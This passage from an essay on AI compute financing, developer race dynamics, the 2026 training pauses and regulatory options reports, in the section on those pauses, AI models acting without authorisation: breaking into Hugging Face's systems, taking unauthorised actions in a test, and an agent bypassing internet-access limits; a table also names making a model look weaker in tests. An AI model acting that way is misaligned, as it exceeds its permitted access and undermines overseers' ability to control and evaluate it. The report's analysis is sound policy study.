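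Oracle carries part of the risk, because it must build data centres before OpenAI can use and pay for them. Oracle says it has arranged all the financing it needs through share sales, debt, supplier credit, and equipment and advance payments from customers, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still have to repay its lenders.

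### How suppliers help to finance the chips

Anthropic can lease some of this equipment instead of buying it. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, which first agreed to lease them for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows the money from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It buys the systems in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the investors.

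Broadcom guarantees part of the debt but lends none of the money. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. The proceeds go first to the senior lenders, who provide $30 billion. Broadcom covers what these lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion. The junior lenders, who provide the other $4.5 billion, have no guarantee and receive only what is left of the proceeds.

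The losses depend on the resale price. In the simplest case, Anthropic defaults when it has repaid nothing, and Broadcom sells the equipment.

| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $0 | $0 | $2.5bn |
| $15bn | $15bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| $0 | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

Junior lenders receive 8.5 per cent interest, while most of the senior debt pays 5.75 per cent. On that $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because part of it reflects that senior lenders are repaid first and so lose less in a default.

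Data centres can be financed in much the same way. Data-centre developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build facilities for Fluidstack, which will supply the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Guarantees of this kind speed up construction because they let a young company borrow on an older company's credit. They also expose the guarantor to losses if demand for AI falls, because Anthropic would then be most likely to default and used AI chips would probably sell for the least. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. In the $63 billion deal, Broadcom's exposure could reach another $43 billion. The ratings agency Moody's has warned that the risk to Broadcom would grow if it made several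 such deals in a short time.

Anthropic's shareholders could also bear some of the cost. A March 2026 agreement lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its rent to Broadcom in convertible notes. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price, so $85 of debt would buy $100 of shares.

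### When suppliers are also investors

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and can invest another $20 billion. Mint's *Explained* adds that Amazon has agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion more, in stages, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. If Anthropic delayed its expansion, it would therefore delay some of its funding. OpenAI has similar ties. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026), Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its contract for Amazon's cloud services at the same time.

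Critics worry that this money goes in a circle. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier records $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Demand for chips may look stronger than demand for AI, and a loss of confidence would reduce both the investment and the sales.

Anthropic replies that its customers want more than it can supply. Its accounts partly support this, since they show that it paid a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter. Its revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion, two and a half times what Amazon has invested in it since 2023, so Amazon's money cannot explain most of its sales. But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2030, when many of the contracts will still have years to run.

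### Do the contracts require larger training runs?

Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for training, research and serving customers. If it paused training, it could use some of the chips to answer more requests, so it would lose much less than if it had to switch them off.

Anthropic could not shift all its spending to serving customers at once, though. In the first half of 2026, it took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers. It spent at least $5.9 billion more on training, research and internal use. To earn the same return on that money by serving customers, it would have needed another $40 billion of sales in those six months, about two and a half times what it sold. Customers probably would not have bought that much without large price cuts.

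Some contracts specify how a developer will use the capacity. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia includes three gigawatts for inference and two for training, and its agreement with the chipmaker Cerebras is for inference. Most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work outside large training runs, so even chips meant for research may not be used to train a larger model. The contracts therefore give developers a strong reason to keep their chips in use but only an indirect reason to train larger models. Developers need revenue to make the payments, and they may lose customers if a rival's model is better.

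### What could slow scaling without any law?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, though investors could stop providing the money. It points out that investors lent Anthropic's suppliers nearly $50 billion for a plan Anthropic had announced when its revenue was much smaller. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the prices in Epoch AI's account, chips and debt-financed buildings cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, so this would cost about $900 billion. Altman's 2025 figures imply a similar price of $47 billion per gigawatt.

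That evidence comes from one company, whose revenue then rose about fivefold in months. Investors' confidence can also change quickly. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in November. Anthropic still sold its shares for more than planned, and they rose 17 per cent on their first day.

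Electricity has already changed some developers' plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI has paused a British project because of high energy costs, dropped a site in Norway and decided against expanding one in Texas. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of American capacity years early, although that includes capacity it has only contracted. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, and that it warns in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections.

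Developers also have to wait for hardware. Anthropic warns of possible shortages of chips and data-centre equipment, and expects some of the TPU capacity it has reserved to arrive only between 2028 and 2031. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which only a few companies make, so a memory shortage can delay finished systems even when the processors are ready. Spending more does not help much in the short run if the factories are already full.

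For now, these limits leave room for rapid growth. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027 is about 1.8 times what it would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate, although payments and accounting costs do not match exactly. A regulation slows scaling only to the extent that it holds developers below the pace that money, power and hardware would have allowed. If a data centre would have waited a year for its grid connection anyway, a six-month permit review during that year would not delay it.

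## Why is it hard for one company to slow down?

A developer that can get enough money, electricity and chips could still choose to delay training its next model. It would bear most of the losses from waiting, while everyone would benefit from the lower risk, including rivals that had not waited. Each company might therefore find that it does better by carrying on, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

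### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

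A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the team dislikes losing. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains about εse/µ. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

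s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. With five teams, µ at 2 and e at 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent.

The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This isn't worthwhile for the second team if the leader's safety level is Δ/e or lower. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, so halving its lead halves its safety level, unless the lead is large enough for it to choose complete safety.

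In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the bigger risks. With µ at 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

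In the table, a disaster is always more likely with more teams. It is also more likely with more enmity, except when there are two teams and neither knows any team's capability, because they then choose complete safety at both levels of enmity. Outside the table, extra teams occasionally lower the risk. With µ at 4, e at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat four others than one. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Real developers know much more than that, since they publish test results and sell to the same customers.

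The model has one finish line and one winner, but real developers release new models every few months, and a company in second place can still earn a lot. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the race may have no end and that being first is not always an advantage. A follower can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. If being first brings little advantage, developers have less reason to skimp on safety.

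### When can companies afford to be careful?

Askell and colleagues, all of them then at OpenAI, asked what would make companies in such a race cooperate. In their game, each of two companies either keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety or cuts it. A company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, the company should be careful too when

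p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

The left side is what the company gains by being careful when its rival is also careful, and the right side is what it loses by being careful alone. The numbers below are invented.

| | a | b | c | d | Be careful if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 75% |
| Both gain more from shared caution | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 50% |
| Being careful alone costs less | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 50% |
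| Exploiting a careful rival pays less | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| Shared carelessness is worse | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 50% |
| Exploiting a careful rival pays more | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | Never |

Trust matters in every row except the last, where a company does better by cutting safety even if it is certain that its rival will not.

Rapid progress could push developers towards that last row. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already use their models to help build the next ones, and if this works well enough, a small lead could grow quickly. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes this in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress also makes the game more like one that companies play only once, with no later round in which to reward a rival's caution or punish its carelessness.

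Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that a company can start a "race to the top" by adopting safer practices that attract staff, customers and good publicity. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that rivals almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. In the game above, this would raise the value of a and lower that of c.

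Amodei bases this on his experience, not on measurement. He admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards more powerful AI. He argues that if even the best practices are inadequate, improving them isn't worth speeding up the second race.

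### What Anthropic and OpenAI stopped in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the race model predicts for a leader whose rivals know its position in the race. thezvi also concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down several times that year without an agreement.

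The longest delay was to Claude Mythos, which had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. thezvi's *AI #163* describes how Anthropic first gave the model to cybersecurity companies so that they could fix the flaws before others exploited them. Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion in early April, although it might have risen faster if Mythos had been on general sale.

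In August, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training after models acted without authorisation in security tests. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI wanted time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, covering only the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Outsiders can see little sign of what the companies lost by pausing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, AFP reported, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

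OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, so it probably lost one or two months of revenue from an improved model.

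On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model. The company wanted to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

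| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | Access for cybersecurity companies | February to June |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Other training | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning; outside cyber tests | Other training, by Anthropic's account | Several weeks |
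| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on less capable models | OpenAI gave no end date |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra by late November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research; sales of existing models | At least six weeks for pretraining; releases wait for better detection of misuse |

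Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait longer.

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will probably lose them in 2027, when the postponed model would have been ready.

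### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay, since the price might have fallen if they had expected caution to be expensive. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists three other possible causes: reports of coming news from Anthropic about encryption, speculation that its November revenue had beaten expectations, and the addition of its shares to the MSCI global indexes at the close of trading, which requires funds that track those indexes to buy them. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) suggests that investors may also think a cautious company is better placed with regulators, but says that outsiders cannot tell which factor was decisive.

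Anthropic's shares had already started to recover from a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and they reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Close readers of the October prospectus also knew about the delay already, since Tech Trenches found a statement there that Anthropic had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. At most, the price suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

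### Why did they slow down?

Concern about safety best explains the decisions to withhold finished models. Anthropic could have sold Mythos in February and OpenAI could have sold GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so both gave up revenue by waiting. But caution and self-interest are hard to separate, because a serious incident would also hurt the developer, and Fortune notes that both companies were preparing to list their shares at the time of the August pauses.

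The November delay is harder to judge because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches raises this objection and adds that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start. It still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which could make future delays easier to check. But thezvi says the evaluators have not received all the promised access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

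Critics suspect Anthropic of using safety to gain a commercial advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow would let established developers shut out newcomers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because companies that capture their regulators usually do it slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public.

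Commercial advantage explains Anthropic's call for legislation better than it explains the company's delay. If every developer had to wait, Anthropic could keep any lead it had, but by waiting alone it loses some of that lead. The delay may still help it commercially if it makes its case to Congress more convincing. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wants written into law.

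The delay may also have lowered Anthropic's costs, since it could serve customers with the idle chips instead of renting more at short notice. But its long contracts mean it saves little by pretraining later, and it was not short of cash. Lower costs may have made the decision easier, but there is no direct evidence that they caused it.

Finally, the delay may be too short to matter. Anthropic gave Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all its work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at its earlier pace. It did not stop all its work,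 and Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to make up part of the lost time.

The six-week November delay is also short compared with the time Amodei says safety research needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is less than an eighth of a year.

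Six weeks is a long time, however, compared with the gap between rival companies. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead by waiting six weeks, and the delay would make little difference to safety.

### Why can't rivals simply agree to wait?

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that developers should agree on common safety rules, because otherwise a careful company will lose out to competitors that ignore the risks, UA.News reports. In September, Amodei had warned that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

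Competition law could prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. These laws exist because rivals that agree to produce less, or to stop improving their products, can charge more for what they already sell. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to train a larger model before a certain date, customers would have to wait for better models, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Customers who win such a case in the United States can recover three times their losses.

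Safety concerns may not be enough to defend an agreement to pause under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that companies cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A court could see a pause differently, since the companies would still compete on price and on their existing models, but their lawyers could not promise that it would.

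Competition law leaves room for other kinds of cooperation. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can work together on safety while they compete on everything else. Joint research into safer training, or a shared method for testing models, would leave each company free to decide what to build and when to release it. A joint limit on the size or timing of training runs would do more to slow the race, but it carries more legal risk because it would take away that freedom. A company can also decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

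A law that required every frontier developer to wait would remove most of this legal problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its rivals. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a requirement. Congress could instead exempt certain safety agreements from competition law, but any company could still refuse to join them.

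A mandate would also change the incentives. In the last row of the cooperation table, no amount of trust makes caution worthwhile. If its rival is careful, a company gets 9 for being careless and 8 for being careful too. If its rival is careless, it gets 4 for being careless and 1 for being careful. A fine worth 4 on any company that cut its safety would reduce the payoffs for carelessness to 5 and 0, so a company would do better to be careful whatever its rival did, as long as inspectors caught more than three-quarters of violations. The law would not apply to developers in countries that had not adopted it, which is one reason Amodei still opposes a complete pause.

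Companies in other industries seem to cooperate better when a government can punish those that do not. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, while chemical companies have a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a federal regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. They give a similar explanation for why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe products expensive for these companies.

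Any limit on the pace of development also needs a measure of each company's progress. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a number calculated directly from the loss, and has published its own results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Armstrong and colleagues find that, in their model, companies that know one another's positions take more risks than companies that know nothing, although the researchers accept that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Inspectors could use comparable figures to enforce a limit, but without a limit, companies would learn from the same figures how much caution they had to give up to compete.

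## Which rules could change the decision to train?

A government that wants to slow frontier developers can raise the cost of training, make developers wait, set conditions they must meet, or forbid some training. Enforcing any of these rules requires measuring something, and some measurements come too late to affect the decision to train.

| Rule | Effect on the developer | Who acts, and when | What they measure | How a developer could get around it |
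|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | Small cost | Developer and auditor, on fixed dates or before release | Documents and test results | Write vague reports or choose a lenient auditor |
| Compute tax | Cost that grows with the run | Tax office, as the developer uses chips | Chip-hours or FLOP | Train abroad or more efficiently |
| Liability | Uncertain cost | Courts, after harm | Harm, and whether the developer took reasonable care | Have too little money to pay |
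| Waiting period | Lost time | Agency, once a model exists | Dates, and the gain over the previous model | Describe capability research as safety work |
| Licence or safety standard | Condition | Agency, before training, internal use or release | Capability and safeguards | Make the model look weaker in tests |
| Compute cap | Prohibition above a limit | Agency, before training | FLOP | Split up the run, or move compute to stages that do not count |
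| Ban on superintelligence | Prohibition above a level of ability | Agency and prosecutors, at any time | Capability compared with people's | Dispute the definition or move abroad |

### How much delay does a cost buy?

Suppose a developer's spending grows by a factor g each year and a rule raises the cost of compute by a fraction t. A run that used to cost K now costs K(1 + t), so the developer has to wait until its spending has grown by a further factor of 1 + t. That takes

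delay in years = ln(1 + t)/ln(g)

The cost of the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. With g at 2.4, the formula gives these delays:

| Rise in the cost of compute | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% | 900% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 4 days | 40 days | 5.6 months | 9.5 months | 2.6 years |

Reporting and audit requirements would barely affect the decision to train. If they cost Anthropic $100 million a year (an invented figure), that would be less than 1 per cent of the $11.9 billion a year it was spending on compute for training, research and internal use in early 2026. The delay would be three or four days. Reports can still matter if courts, customers or officials can act on them.

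The formula assumes that the rule doesn't change how much developers spend over time, but it might. Investors might provide less money because each run earns a lower return, which would make the delay longer. Or a developer might raise more money to keep up with a rival, and there would be hardly any delay. A company that only just recovers its development costs might stop scaling if those costs doubled, while one that recovers them in a few months might carry on.

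A tax at a constant rate also delays growth only once. After that, training runs grow as fast as before, but reach each size 40 days or nine months later than they would have without the tax. To slow the yearly growth of compute from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 1.5, a government would have to raise the after-tax price of compute by 60% every year. After five years, the tax would be more than nine times the pre-tax price.

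Liability adds a cost that the developer has to estimate for itself. Full liability would stop the $1 billion run described earlier, with its 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of harm, but only if the developer could pay the damages and agreed that the risk was that high.

### What a compute threshold counts

Most rules of this kind need a way to decide which developers they apply to. A compute threshold imposes duties on developers whose training runs use more than a set amount of compute, without forbidding those runs. Developers can calculate a run's compute from the number of parameters and training tokens before they start, so an agency can know in advance which runs to look at.

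Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would train a network of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. The training run would cost only about $22 million at the chip price and utilisation used earlier, which many companies could afford. Anthropic therefore proposed applying the duties only to developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

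A compute threshold on each training run misses much of the work that makes models more capable. Experiments usually fall below it, even though OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its R&D compute budget in 2024 on work other than final runs. Reinforcement learning may or may not count towards the threshold. If the law counts only pretraining, a developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning without reaching it.

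The count also excludes compute used for inference, so a user can get better results from a model by letting it work for longer, without changing its legal status. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. Anthropic expects this, and proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting all of a company's compute instead. The company would log each job in chip-hours, along with its purpose, user, model and type of chip, and publish the share of compute used to make models more capable. A rule could then limit that share. In their example, it falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. The company could keep its chips in use, which matters if it has to pay for them anyway.

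This limit, too, would delay capability research by only a fixed amount of time. If total compute kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, capability research would be back at its old level after about 16 months unless the government lowered the share again. The limit also depends on companies labelling their work honestly, since the same chips can do either kind. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method can't reliably verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. They think further auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

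### A tax or a cap?

A government that wants less training compute can tax it or cap the amount. If officials knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, they could get the same result either way. Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) whether a tax or a cap is better when they do not know.

Suppose compute turns out to be worth more to developers than officials expected. With a tax, developers buy more of it than planned, which brings extra benefits and extra harm. With a cap, the quantity stays the same, and society forgoes both. If the value of an extra unit falls in a straight line as developers use more, and the harm from an extra unit rises in a straight line, the average advantage of the tax is

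σ²(b − m)/(2b²)

Here b is how fast the value of an extra unit falls as units are added, m is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises, and σ is the typical size of the officials' error about the value. The tax is better than the cap if b is greater than m, and worse if b is smaller.

For example, suppose b is $1 billion and the typical error is $2 billion. If each unit does $0.25 billion more harm than the one before, the tax is better by $1.5 billion on average. If each does $4 billion more, the cap is better by $6 billion on average, because it prevents overshoots, and even a small one would be very harmful.

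The case for a cap is therefore strongest if harm rises steeply beyond some scale, perhaps because models above it could escape human control. But nobody knows where that point is. If it could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range of compute, the expected harm rises gradually across that range, which weakens the case for a strict limit at any one level.

Uncertainty about the harm alone is no reason to prefer a tax or a cap, since officials would base both on the same mistaken estimate. It does favour the cap if the same surprise makes a model both more valuable and more dangerous, as an unexpected ability to find software flaws probably would. Under a tax, developers would train more after such a discovery, just when officials would want them to train less.

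### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. The framework Anthropic published with the essay is mostly about inspection. As The Decoder describes it, developers above the threshold would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Independent evaluators would test their models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to aviation, where an aircraft has to pass inspection before it enters service.

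Inspection before release could make training more attractive. In the example of the $1 billion run, the developer's expected gain was $0.645 billion and society's expected loss was $0.255 billion. If an inspector could recognise the 1 per cent of models that would do serious harm, and blocked only those, society and the developer would each gain $0.745 billion on average. The developer would gain more than before because it would no longer risk paying $10 billion in damages. The run would stay profitable even if the inspector also blocked harmless models at random, as long as it blocked fewer than about 43 per cent of them.

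A good release test can prevent a lot of harm without slowing developers down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly distinguishes delays to release, which don't affect the growth of capabilities, from limits on compute or automated research. A release test also doesn't prevent harm that models cause during development, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

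The five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November would apply earlier. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Regulators could stop training and internal use as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do. Amodei also wants a waiting period and safety conditions that depend on a model's capability.

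The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. During that time, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next frontier models, except for safety work. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker.

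The comparison makes sense because the same wait slows a fast cycle more than a slow one. If a developer produced a new generation every 12 months and made no progress during the wait, 90 extra days would slow it by about 20 per cent. If AI had shortened the cycle to four months, the slowdown would be over 40 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. Developers would also have a reason to improve their models in steps too small to count as "much more capable".

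For his last principle, Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies devote to capabilities, but preferred capability thresholds set by an agency. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safeguards had improved to match. He did not suggest values for the thresholds. Such a rule would restrict dangerous models that used little compute, but not large models that were harmless.

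But it is hard to apply to training, because nobody can test a model before it exists. An agency would have to rely on a forecast, and AISI's forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy was wrong. The agency could pause the run for tests, or require safeguards strong enough for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce. Requiring those safeguards is safer but would also delay many runs that produce disappointing models.

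Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm if they fail to take reasonable care. According to thezvi, he also supports three federal bills on the control of AI chips: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

### OpenAI's limit on prediction loss

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on the same day, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but only after showing that they could handle the risks of the next level. The first requirement would be that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

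The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for this eight days earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he associates with each level:

| Loss on OpenAI's test | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
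| 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Pachocki expects new abilities but does not know which |

OpenAI measures this loss on its own computer code, which is easier to predict than web text, so the figures are much lower than those in Hoffmann's formula. Pachocki admits that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He still wants developers to promise not to go below a given loss until they can monitor their models well enough.

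Such a limit could soon matter. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki reports a burst of mathematical results at a loss of 0.76. Getting from there to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

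Developers can forecast a model's loss before a large run, so under a rule based on loss they would know whether a planned model was likely to break it. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute limit misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason, though he is not sure it is exactly the right measure.

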